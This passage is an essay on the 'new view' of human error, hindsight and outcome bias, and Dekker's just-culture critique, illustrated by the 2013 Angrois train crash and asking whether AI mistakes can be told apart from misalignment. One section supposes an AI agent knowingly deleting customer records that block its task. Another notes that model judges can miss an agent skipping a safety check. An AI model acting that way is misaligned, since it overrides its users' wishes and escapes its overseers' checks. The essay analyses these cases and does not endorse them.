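# The new view of human error, and whether its critique of blame applies to AI mistakes and misalignment

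## Background: error, violation and just culture

The "new view" of human error is the position in safety research that when a pilot, nurse or train driver does something that ends in an accident, calling it "human error" doesn't explain it. People who hold the "old view" treat the error as the cause and stop there. Sidney Dekker, the new view's best-known advocate, has extended the argument from how accidents happen to who can fairly be blamed for them.

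### One crash, two accounts

On 24 July 2013 a train from Madrid to Ferrol derailed on a curve at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela in north-west Spain. About 80 people died. Sam Cromie tells the story twice in *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, a set of lecture slides from Trinity College Dublin. In the first version the driver, Francisco José Garzón, was driving at twice the speed limit while talking on his mobile phone. He had reportedly boasted about how fast he drove trains. Four days after the crash he faced 79 charges of homicide.

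The second version adds context to the same facts. The speeds Garzón had boasted of are normal and permitted on the high-speed sections. The phone call was with a railway colleague, and it went on while the train covered more than 5.5 kilometres and came out of the last tunnel before the curve. By his own account, Garzón was no longer sure where he was. That stretch of line had no system that would slow the train if he did not.

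The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014) gives the most detailed record of the call. Garzón answered the train manager on the company's mobile phone about six kilometres before the curve, at close to 200 km/h, with every signal showing a clear track. He braked a hundred seconds later. The train passed the last signal at 195 km/h and derailed at 179 km/h, where the limit was 80. Garzón told a judge a week later that the two men had been discussing which platform to take at a station, according to the Associated Press' *Spanish Train Crash Driver Identifies Caller* (2013). Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024) points out that the station lay beyond Santiago, so the conversation could have waited.

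Spain had two train protection systems in use on the route. The national one, ASFA, warns the driver where to brake and checks the train's speed only close to its signals. The European one, ERTMS, monitors the speed continuously and brakes the train itself when it goes too fast. The line had ERTMS along most of its length but not at its two ends, one of which included the curve. On this class of train, the on-board half of ERTMS had also been off since June 2012. Miguel Bustos (2026) recounts in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* that it kept causing unwanted stops and delays, so the operator, Renfe, went back to ASFA, and Adif, the public company in charge of the track, agreed. One witness told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that this was the main cause of the accident because it left the driver as the only safety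 barrier.

The Commission instead named excessive speed as the cause, noted that Garzón had exceeded the limits in his timetable, and listed the phone call as a contributory cause. Its recommendations addressed speed signs and automatic braking. Railway Technology reported that in 2016 the European Railway Agency asked why the Commission had emphasized "one human error" rather than root causes. The agency also found that the inquiry had not been independent, because the traffic safety directors of both Adif and Renfe had sat on the investigating team.

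The criminal case took more than twelve years. The first judicial investigation found that speed was "the sole cause of the accident" and left Garzón the only person charged, according to the International Business Times. The investigation reopened in 2016 after victims' families complained, and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety, became the second defendant. In July 2024 the judge, Elena Fernández Currás, convicted both men and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. She convicted Cortabitarte on the grounds that Adif had opened the line without assessing the risk at the curve, and so had left the train's speed entirely up to the driver.

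In January 2026 an appeal court in A Coruña upheld the driver's conviction and, by two votes to one, acquitted the official. As Bustos summarizes the ruling, the majority found that no clear rule in 2011 had required an extra risk study, and that nobody had proved with near-certainty that such a study would have prevented the crash. The majority also stressed that it had judged the 2011 decisions by what people knew at the time, without "retrospective bias". New-view writers ask for the same precaution, though usually for the person at the controls. The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, held that European standards did require the assessment and that skipping it had put the whole burden on the driver.

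No further appeal is possible. The courts found safety defects in the line, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026), but could not attribute them to the one Adif official who was tried. Several judges had complained that Adif's fragmented organization made it hard to work out who was responsible for what. Garzón is therefore the only person convicted. Libertad Digital's *La juez suspende la entrada en prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Fernández Currás suspended his prison term until the government decides on a pardon. She supports a pardon, and the prosecutors support a partial one.

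### Error, violation and the culpability line

The psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* (1990) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defined an error as a planned action that fails to achieve what the person intended, for reasons other than chance. If the execution goes wrong, the error is a slip, such as pressing the wrong switch, or a lapse, such as forgetting a step. If people do what they meant to do but the plan was bad, the error is a planning mistake. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure that exists to keep the work safe. The person who commits one usually intends no harm, and a person who does is a saboteur. Reason did not think that violations always deserve blame, and some kinds are ordinary practice in whole workplaces.

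A violation differs from an error in that the person meant to depart from the rule. Neither the outcome nor the mere fact that someone broke a rule determines which it was. The courts convicted Garzón for prolonged inattention brought on by the phone call. He knew the route, and he seems to have lost his place on it rather than decided to ignore the limit. In Reason's terms that is an error, even though the Commission described him as "in breach" of the speed requirements and Spanish law punishes gross negligence with prison.

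Organizations care about the distinction because they depend on staff to report near-accidents, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. But a policy of never blaming anyone leaves the organization no way to deal with an employee who turns up drunk or ignores the rules for fun. A just culture is a policy meant to avoid both problems. Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people gain from reporting safety information but also know "where the line must be drawn between acceptable and unacceptable behavior".

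That line mostly follows the division between error and violation. People who make errors usually get support or retraining, while people who knowingly break the rules usually have to account for it. Reason's decision tree turns this into a procedure. The version Cromie reproduces starts with whether the person intended the action and whether they intended its consequences. Later questions cover drugs, medical conditions and whether the person knowingly broke a workable procedure. The tree also includes a substitution test, under which blame is inappropriate if colleagues say they could have made the same error in the same circumstances.

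Even after classifying an act by intention, a manager still has to decide what the person deserves. Cromie's slides describe a junior technician, George, who used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, at a cost of $200,000. The possible discipline ranges from nothing to dismissal. Cromie then adds that the company stocked only one of the correct tools because it was expensive, that another unit was using it, and that the wait was an hour. George had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. His manager had just told him that the task had better be done when the manager got back, and that same morning George had received a doctor's letter calling him in for tests on a lump on his head. Assuming George knew the tool was unapproved, he committed a violation with or without these added facts, but they change how harsh a punishment seems fair. Dekker draws a stronger conclusion from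 cases like this, that the culpability line is a social judgment and not a feature of the conduct.

### The old view and the new view

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, contrasts two views of human error. On the old view, engineered systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. Safety improves when the system is protected from people through selection, training, procedures, automation and discipline. On the new view, no system is inherently safe. Every system has conflicting goals, such as running on time and running with the best protection switched on, and the people who work in it have to create safety while pursuing them all. An error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system and is systematically connected to people's tools, tasks and surroundings. Investigators can trace and change these connections, but to do so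 they have to work out why the action made sense to the person at the time.

Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist hired by the US Army Air Force, found a connection of this sort during the Second World War, decades before anyone spoke of a new view. B-17 bombers were crashing on landing unusually often. Chapanis found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and that pilots busy with a landing were pulling up the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports that such "pilot errors" virtually disappeared after this and similar work on cockpit design. Discipline would probably have achieved little, since the pilots were often as puzzled by their errors as the psychologists were.

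Until the 1970s, accident investigators looked mainly for broken equipment. They then began to focus on human error, a change that Read and colleagues connect with disasters such as the collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977 and the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In a 1983 position paper for a NATO conference on human error, David Woods urged researchers to look behind the error to the design that had induced it. Erik Hollnagel went further that year and questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all. He wanted researchers to study how people decide and act in general, including how their decisions and actions vary. In 1994, Woods published *Behind Human Error* with Leila Johannesen, Nadine Sarter and Richard Cook, an anaesthesiologist who studied medical accidents. Dekker's 2002 paper draws on that book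 throughout.

Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, traces the same history and credits Dekker with coining the term. That gives Dekker slightly too much credit, because his paper takes both labels from earlier publications, one of them by Reason. Dekker could still count Reason as an ally at that point. His more radical argument against Reason's legacy came shortly afterwards, and Le Coze notes that Dekker's predecessors had not gone so far. The new view also has critics within safety research, including the engineer Nancy Leveson and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins.

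The old view is still common outside safety research. Read and colleagues cite the common claim that human failure causes between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. They also cite a US road safety agency that attributes 94 per cent of road crashes to the driver. In October 2026, after two trains collided at Urda, in central Spain, killing 69 people, the transport minister, Óscar Puente, focused on an "inexplicable" order from the control centre to one of the trains, Praza Pública reported. For Dekker, an error "demands an explanation", so an investigation should begin with the order, and an official who calls it inexplicable has stopped too early.

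### The same question for AI

Read and colleagues observe that people also use figures like the 94 per cent to argue for replacing humans with automation. Some of that automation now consists of language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue any text it receives. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools and run it in a loop. The surrounding software carries out any command the model writes, such as one to run a program or send an email, and feeds the result back so that the model can choose its next step. An agent can go on like this for hours without anyone checking each step. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can read it afterwards, although it may leave out what produced the action.

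Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. It might have mistaken the live records for test data, or it might have understood that nobody wanted them deleted and done it anyway because they stood in the way of finishing its task. The first would be an AI mistake, meaning harm that the system causes without realizing it. The second would be misalignment in a narrow sense, meaning that the system knowingly acts against what its users or developers want. This distinction resembles Reason's distinction between error and violation, since both depend on what was going on in the actor, not on the damage. If Dekker is right that people draw such distinctions after the event and to suit themselves, then a developer's finding of "mistake" may deserve no more trust than a railway's finding of "driver error".

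The question is whether anyone can tell AI mistakes from misalignment in a way that survives this critique, without depending on the outcome or on who is judging. There is at least one reason to think this might be easier with machines than with people. Investigators could not put Garzón back in the cab a hundred times, with and without the phone call, and count how often he braked in time, but they can do something close to that with a language model.

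## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Everyone who has officially judged Garzón's phone call, from the Commission to the appeal court, already knew that about 80 people had died. Psychologists have found two ways that this knowledge distorts judgment. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. After the crash, it seems obvious that a driver on the phone would miss that curve. Outcome bias makes the decision look worse even when the estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Someone could agree that the call was very unlikely to end in a crash and still think worse of Garzón than of a driver who took the same call and braked in time.

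Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish two ways that knowing the outcome can change how people judge a decision. It can raise their estimate of how probable that outcome was, which makes the decision look bad. It can also affect their verdict directly. Both can happen at once in an ordinary inquiry, so separating them takes an experiment that holds the probability constant.

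### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated how likely each of four outcomes was. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four groups read a false ending.

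Students who read no ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. A false report that the Gurkas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurka victory from 21 to 38 per cent. Across four events and six runs of the experiment, students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts they considered important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight than the others did to a remark that the British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Accident reports contain many warning signs that stand out for the same reason.

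In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not been told the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. This third task is the closest to that of an investigator, who has to work out what a driver or surgeon could have foreseen, and students did hardly any better at it than at answering for themselves.

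FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat these results, two of which failed. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used 890 participants and successfully repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know. The exact figures from 1975 therefore deserve little trust. The effect itself has more support, since *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists earlier studies that found it in surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters.

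### Outcome bias

To rule out hindsight, Baron and Hershey told people the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases, decisions that succeeded were rated 0.70 points higher on average. This may understate the effect, because every student saw both versions and many repeated the earlier answer they remembered.

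The students might have suspected that the physician knew things that the short description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could know only the odds. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200 instead, they thought less of that choice when they learned that he would have won the $300.

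Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven who said no had shown the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had kept the outcome out of their ratings, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes changed the ratings. It compared separate groups, so nobody could copy an earlier answer.

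Knowing the outcome also changes how professionals judge work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 practising anaesthesiologists who judged the cases were less likely to rate the same care as appropriate when the injury was permanent. Caplan and colleagues had a practical reason to test this, because their cases came from a large study of insurance claims that relied on similar reviewers to judge when substandard care had contributed to an injury (APSF, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*).

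### Negligence, and warning people about hindsight

Courts have to judge precautions after those precautions have failed. American negligence law often uses Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant was careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. That probability must be the one a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can do this. They had 76 Stanford students watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth, Minnesota. A third of the students heard a planning meeting about whether the city should pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator made sense if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. The other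 students heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial. The city had not hired anyone, and in the bridge's first winter a loose barge and some ice had lodged under it, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. These students were told to hold the city liable if, given what it knew when it decided, the chance of a flood had been above 10 per cent.

Of the students at the meeting, 24 per cent would have hired the operator, while 57 per cent of those at the trial found the city negligent for not hiring one.

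Half of the trial group received warnings against hindsight. The judge told them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that "hindsight vision is always 20/20". The defence lawyer asked them to imagine a winter with no flood and an operator sitting idle in a booth. The warnings made almost no difference. Of the students who received them, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of those who did not.

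With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning. The comparison between meeting and trial isn't perfect either, because people at a trial are more likely to look for someone to blame. But the warning's failure fits the earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski review. Urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and telling them about the bias had all failed to reduce it. Some researchers had reduced the bias, but not eliminated it, by making people state reasons why things might have gone another way. This demands more of people than a suggestion to imagine a different outcome.

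The surest remedy would be to hide the outcome from whoever judges the conduct. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials for this purpose, but a jury in a negligence case can hardly avoid learning that something went wrong. The judges in A Coruña also knew the outcome when they undertook to assess Adif's decisions without "retrospective bias". Intending to avoid the bias probably doesn't achieve much on its own, although the judges did acquit the official, and hindsight would have pushed them towards convicting him.

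### What investigators add

The people in these experiments received a finished account, but after a real accident someone has to write one, usually by starting from the damage and working backwards. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where a person starting from the entrance could have got lost.

Working back also has no natural end, since every cause has causes of its own. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concludes in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop rule". The search tends to end at something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, preferably something with a known cure. Human error suits this rule because everybody recognizes it and retraining or discipline is always available as the cure. Hollnagel, in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*,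 finds the same habit in Nietzsche's principle that "any explanation is better than none".

In tracing the causes of the Angrois accident, the Commission stopped at the train's speed, while the witness in parliament went back to the decision to switch off ERTMS. Both described the events correctly, but some stopping points are more useful than others. Leplat and Rasmussen, in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, propose analysing accident reports for possible improvements to safety. By that standard, what the Commission recommended about automatic braking was more useful than its conclusion about the cause.

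Where the investigator stops and how the report tells the story may influence what readers want done. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) tested this in *Accident Report Interpretation* with 93 employees of construction companies. In the accident they chose, a 3.8 kg tool slipped off a bolt, fell eight floors through a scaffold and landed about three metres from another crew, hurting nobody. Each employee read one of three reports on it and proposed about three corrective actions.

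The first was the real report with the names changed. It told a single story in chronological order, and noted that the two fitters had listed drop mats and tool lanyards on their own risk assessment but used neither, although the lanyards were in a bag next to them. The second summarized the accident in a paragraph, then covered strengths and weaknesses in the briefing, the tools, the workplace and so on. The third gave each person's account word for word. About 28 per cent of the actions that readers of the first report proposed were directed at the people involved, for example retraining them, compared with 8 per cent for the second report and 5 per cent for the third. Only readers of the first report proposed punishment, in four of their 99 suggestions, including "Immediate dismissal of mechanical crew".

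All three groups knew the same outcome, so this difference is in addition to any effect of hindsight. Its cause is hard to identify, because Heraghty wrote the second and third reports for the experiment and included background facts that the first one lacked. A reader of the third report, for instance, learned that the fitters believed the risk assessment form would be used "against them" if anything went wrong. The three researchers reply that the style of a report determines which facts get into it. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts. The four calls for punishment may also have come from as few as two people, and even among readers of the first report, most proposals were for changing the system.

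### Language models as judges

When an AI agent fails, the first reader of the record is now often another language model. Developers use models as judges because agents produce far more text than people can check. These judges may share human biases, and there are some signs that they do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that Matsuura and colleagues found this year that language models comparing clinical timelines shifted their judgments with the outcome, much as hindsight bias predicts. The paper also concludes that asking a model for several estimates does not reliably correct biased judgments.

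Judges can also be too lenient when things end well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias of model judges, which tend to overlook faulty reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct. A judge that sees only the agent's final reply cannot notice a fault that left the reply unchanged, a problem that *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines. Such a judge would pass an agent that skipped a safety check if the reply was unaffected. The bias could also reinforce itself, because some agents write down lessons after each task and consult them later. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether these lessons carry chance results into the next decision.

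*CoLFA* (2026) proposes a method for finding which step made a team of agents fail. The judging model receives the final outcome along with the record, but must assess each step on the information available at that point. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors received much the same instruction and failed to follow it. The method then looks for "the earliest mistake that was decisive for the final failure", which builds a stop rule into the software and assumes that there was such a mistake.

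### When an outcome is evidence

It would be wrong to conclude that outcomes are irrelevant. Suppose that 10 per cent of workers are careless, and that careless work causes harm 5 per cent of the time and careful work 1 per cent. If 1,000 workers do one job each, the 100 careless ones cause five harmful events and the 900 careful ones cause nine. Five of the 14 events therefore come from carelessness. Someone who knows only that a worker caused harm should raise the probability that the worker was careless from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent:

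P(careless | harm) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 0.36

A manager is right to look more closely at this worker than at the others. But if the manager dismisses everyone who causes harm, nearly two-thirds of the people dismissed will be careful workers. A manager who investigates only when something breaks will also miss the 95 of the 100 careless workers who have caused no harm.

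The 36 per cent depends on how much carelessness adds to the risk. If careless work caused harm 2 per cent of the time instead of 5, the figure would be 18 per cent. A second harmful event by the same worker would raise the 36 per cent to about 74 per cent if the two events were independent. A new-view investigator would rightly question that independence, because a worker who has two accidents may be using the most dangerous machine in the building.

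Now suppose that a camera recorded the whole job and the recording shows careful work. The probability of carelessness is then practically zero, however much harm followed. Baron and Hershey make the same distinction based on what the judge knows. The outcome can be a clue to information that the decision-maker had and the judge lacks, which they add is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. But when the judge already has all the relevant information, the outcome adds nothing, and letting it change the verdict is bias.

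By this test, some of the experiments prove more than others. The roulette gambles pass it, but the anaesthetic cases are less clear, because a case summary always leaves something out. If poor care makes permanent injuries more common relative to temporary ones, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that an unmentioned lapse caused a permanent injury. The students at the Duluth trial also had to estimate the chance of a preventable flood "in any year", and a flood in the bridge's first winter is evidence about that. Someone who thought 5 and 15 per cent a year equally likely beforehand should favour 15 by three to one after the flood. But the students should not have used that evidence against the city, which did not have it when it decided.

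*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds that American courts deal with information about outcomes "in a scattershot fashion" and only occasionally acknowledge its relevance. Baron and Hershey accept that harsher punishment can make sense when the consequences are worse, partly because it is usually hard to find out what the person knew, and the severity of the consequences is some evidence of negligence.

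That reason weakens as the record gets better, whether it covers a train journey or an AI agent's reasoning and commands. The Commission could establish Garzón's speed, the length of his call and when he braked. With that much known about his actions, the number of deaths adds little to our knowledge of them, and we can't use it to decide how much blame he deserved for them.

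## The argument that culpability is not a property of the act

Suppose judges had a complete recording of Garzón's journey but did not know that the train had derailed. They would still have to decide whether taking a work call at nearly 200 km/h deserved punishment. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that nothing in such a recording could settle the question. On this view, people assign culpability to an act afterwards; it is not a property of the act, as speed is a property of a train. An organization that wants a just culture should therefore be more concerned with who decides which acts are culpable than with where the line falls.

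Dekker was responding to guidance that promised a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable acts. In 2004 the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government safety group, told organizations that a just culture makes this line clearer. Guidance from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, says that employees must know where the line is and that they wouldn't find a blanket amnesty for unsafe acts credible. Dekker agrees that organizations can't accept everything people report, but he rejects the assumption that acts are acceptable or unacceptable in themselves and that a manager who looks carefully enough can see which.

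### The questions in the decision tree

Decision trees such as Reason's are supposed to separate culpable acts from blameless ones through a series of questions. Dekker goes through the questions and finds that answering each one requires another judgment.

Anyone using the trees has to judge whether the person intended the action and its consequences. In 2006 a nurse in Wisconsin meant to give penicillin to a 16-year-old girl in labour. She connected a bag of epidural painkiller instead, and the girl died. Nobody thought the nurse had wanted this, but prosecutors charged her with criminal neglect, and she faced up to six years in prison. Hardly anyone in a hospital or a cockpit intends harm, so asking about harmful intent identifies very few people, and the law can punish the rest anyway. Dekker also asks what intent is, how anyone would prove it and what expertise they would need.

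Another question in the trees is whether the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. Dekker replies that people at work knowingly adapt procedures all the time, because written rules can't foresee every situation. Calling the adaptation a "violation" already implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong. The trees include a question about whether the procedure was available, workable and correct, to allow for this. But after an accident, it is much easier to find a procedure that would have worked than to judge whether it looked workable to someone short of time and information.

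The trees also include a question about deficient training. A course can fall short of what the job turned out to require and still be better than the industry standard, so the answer depends on which comparison the investigator makes. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, includes a version of the substitution test that refers to people with similar education and experience. Somebody has to choose these people and decide how similar their action would need to be.

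When nobody intended any harm, the verdict often depends on whether the person was negligent. The Global Aviation Information Network defines negligence as conduct below the standard "required as normal in the community", by someone who owes others a duty of care and harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Dekker asks what the normal standard is, how far below it someone has to fall and what counts as reasonable. In *Line Drawing*, a review of the second edition of Dekker's book on just culture, Darby (2012) comments that the definition would give lawyers on both sides of a trial plenty to debate. Because the definition requires harm, it would also build outcome bias into the verdict. A nurse who connects the wrong bag is negligent if the patient dies but not if a colleague notices in time.

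### Labelling theory and the New Zealand surgeon

Dekker's idea that people confer culpability on acts comes from the sociology of crime. In *Outsiders* (1963), the American sociologist Howard Becker argued that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people. He defined a deviant as someone "to whom the label has successfully been applied". The approach became known as labelling theory. It appeals partly because it explains why people who do the same thing are treated differently. Becker observed that, after an arrest, boys from middle-class neighbourhoods did not get as far through the legal process as boys from slums.

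Dekker's other main source is the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie. In *A Suitable Amount of Crime* (2004), Christie wrote that people can understand any unwanted act in dozens of ways, for example as madness, misplaced honour, youthful bravado or crime. A court, a psychiatrist and a priest might each deal with the same act in their own terms.

Dekker applies this to a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or immediately after the surgeon's operations. A professional college had recently found serious deficiencies in the surgeon's work and concluded that the surgeon had managed seven cases incompetently. Its report reached the police, and the surgeon was charged with manslaughter.

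Manslaughter was only one possible description of what had gone wrong. The hospital had no proper quality control, and the surgeon testified that medical students had assisted in place of regular junior staff. Perhaps New Zealand did too little to check foreign surgeons or prepare them for local practice. Pilots have to pass a proficiency check every six months, and perhaps surgeons should too. The problem could also be described as political, a matter of how hospitals outside the capital get their resources and oversight. Each description suggests its own remedy, whether punishment for a crime, more training for a training problem, or votes and lobbying for a political one. Dekker fears that people who accept the criminal description as the true one will stop looking at the others, even though those might do more for future patients.

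But these descriptions can all be true. A surgeon can operate incompetently in a hospital that fails to check its surgeons, in a country that is careless about whom it lets in. Dekker similarly says that every account leaves out what can be seen from other angles. The case therefore shows that the prosecutors' account was incomplete, and perhaps a poor choice, but not that the college could just as well have found the seven cases competent.

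In his book, Becker drew a distinction that would have helped here, between breaking a rule and being labeled a rule-breaker. He called someone who gets the label without having broken the rule "falsely accused", and someone who broke the rule without anyone noticing a "secret deviant". Neither term makes sense unless there is a fact about what the person did that doesn't depend on the label.

### Who decides

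If the facts don't settle whether an act was culpable, much depends on who decides. A 2003 European directive barred states from taking legal action against people who reported incidents, except in cases of gross negligence. Dekker points out that the state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence. An air traffic controller deciding whether to report a near-collision therefore can't be sure of protection. After Dutch prosecutors prosecuted controllers over a near-miss, the number of incidents reported is said to have fallen by half. In New Zealand, prosecutors charged two pilots with manslaughter after a 1995 crash and won access to the cockpit voice recording. Other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights.

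Dekker considers several alternatives to leaving the decision to an ordinary prosecutor and court. In some countries, a judge of instruction examines the prosecutor's case before it goes ahead and can take the industry's interests into account. Others put the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, where prosecutors understand the work. But the regulator may have contributed to the incident through poor oversight, and so may prefer to see a pilot blamed. Professional disciplinary boards also understand the work, but they may sacrifice a colleague to keep the courts out of their affairs. Dekker doesn't choose among these options, and mainly advises organizations and courts to agree in advance on who will judge, since this is easier to settle than where to draw the line.

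The same problem arises inside organizations. In *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), an interview for the patient safety website PSNet, Dekker cites Terry von Thaden's research in hospitals across the United States, which found that doctors typically considered the results of just culture procedures fair and nurses typically considered them unfair. Dekker would therefore include people of different ranks when judging a case. An operating theatre nurse, for example, should help assess a surgeon's conduct.

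Aviation bodies have since taken up this part of the argument. EUROCONTROL, which paid for some of the work behind Dekker's paper, made "Who draws the line?" one of the three main questions in its *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022). *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, a set of slides from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, lists uncertainty about who draws the line and the lack of any appeal among the problems of a punitive just culture.

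### Three claims of different strength

The claim that culpability is "socially constructed" could mean at least three things. The mildest is that knowledge of the outcome or the judge's own interests often distort judgments of culpability. A stronger one is that people choose the standard that separates culpable from acceptable conduct. The strongest is that there is no fact about what the person knew or intended, only stories about it. Dekker's paper moves between these without distinguishing them, and its reasons support some much better than others.

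The evidence for distortion is good, but most of it comes from experiments such as those on hindsight and outcome bias. Von Thaden's finding adds less than it seems to, because if hospitals treat nurses more harshly than doctors, both groups may be describing their own experience accurately. Dekker mentions in the same interview that nurses are often hospital employees while doctors often aren't, so a hospital can dismiss the nurse but not the doctor.

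Dekker's reasons mainly support the claim about standards. A recording could show how long Garzón was on the phone, but not how long a reasonable driver may be. Someone has to set that limit, just as someone set the 80 km/h limit on the curve. The speed at which a train derails constrained the choice of speed limit, but it didn't determine how large the safety margin should be. Observation also can't show how far below normal care a person has to fall before punishment is appropriate.

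The paper gives little support to the strongest claim, although Dekker sometimes comes close to making it. In an extract from a later edition of the book, published as O'Reilly's *Case Study*, Dekker writes that whether a mistake is still honest depends largely on who describes it and how. This is true of other people's opinion of the mistake. But if the honesty itself depended on the description, a persuasive prosecutor could turn the Wisconsin nurse's honest mix-up into a dishonest one after it had happened. Nobody should believe that, and Dekker has the least reason to, because the case against prosecuting her relies on her not having meant to connect that bag.

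Dekker repeatedly assumes facts of this kind, such as that few people in dangerous industries intend harm and that workers knowingly adapt their procedures. Asking how anyone could prove intent is a good question about evidence, but it presupposes that there is something to prove. Dekker also says that judging negligence is "not impossible", and objects only to guidance that treats the result as an objective feature of the act. In a passage that Darby quotes, Dekker calls such judgments "not objective and not unarguable". But people can argue about a question that has a right answer, as they often do in court.

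The strongest claim is also hard to reconcile with the mildest. An investigator who overestimates what a driver could have foreseen is wrong about some fact. If there were no fact about what the driver knew, we could notice that two investigators disagreed, but we couldn't say that the one who knew the outcome had judged worse.

The strongest claim has some truth in borderline cases, because knowing something isn't always all or nothing. Suppose a technician read a rule two years ago and could have recited it if asked, but didn't think of it on the day. It may be pointless to insist on a yes or no answer to whether the technician "knew" the rule. But we can still answer narrower questions, such as whether the technician had read the rule, could have recalled it, and thought of it at the time.

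A psychologist writing in HindSight (2023), a magazine on air traffic safety, makes a related distinction. The psychologist saw controllers' "brain blips" as departures from what the controllers intended, while courts, journalists and other outsiders saw them as departures from their own expectations of controllers. Reason's definition of error uses only the controllers' intentions, so applying it requires finding out what they were trying to do, but not judging what they should have done.

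An AI mistake likewise differs from misalignment in what the system realized when it acted. Biased investigators could get this wrong, and developers could set different thresholds for what they tolerate, but neither would make the distinction meaningless. Only the strongest claim, that there is no fact about what was realized, would do that. Dekker's reasons don't establish that claim for people, and we would need separate evidence to tell whether it holds for AI systems.

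### How maintenance staff judge the same case

If people choose the standard, people who know the same facts may still disagree about what someone deserves. Cromie and Bott tested this by asking aircraft maintenance staff to choose from five levels of discipline, and published the results in *Safety Science* in 2016. The case of George and the unapproved tool comes from Cromie's slides on this research, which also include a manager, Pat, and a new employee, John.

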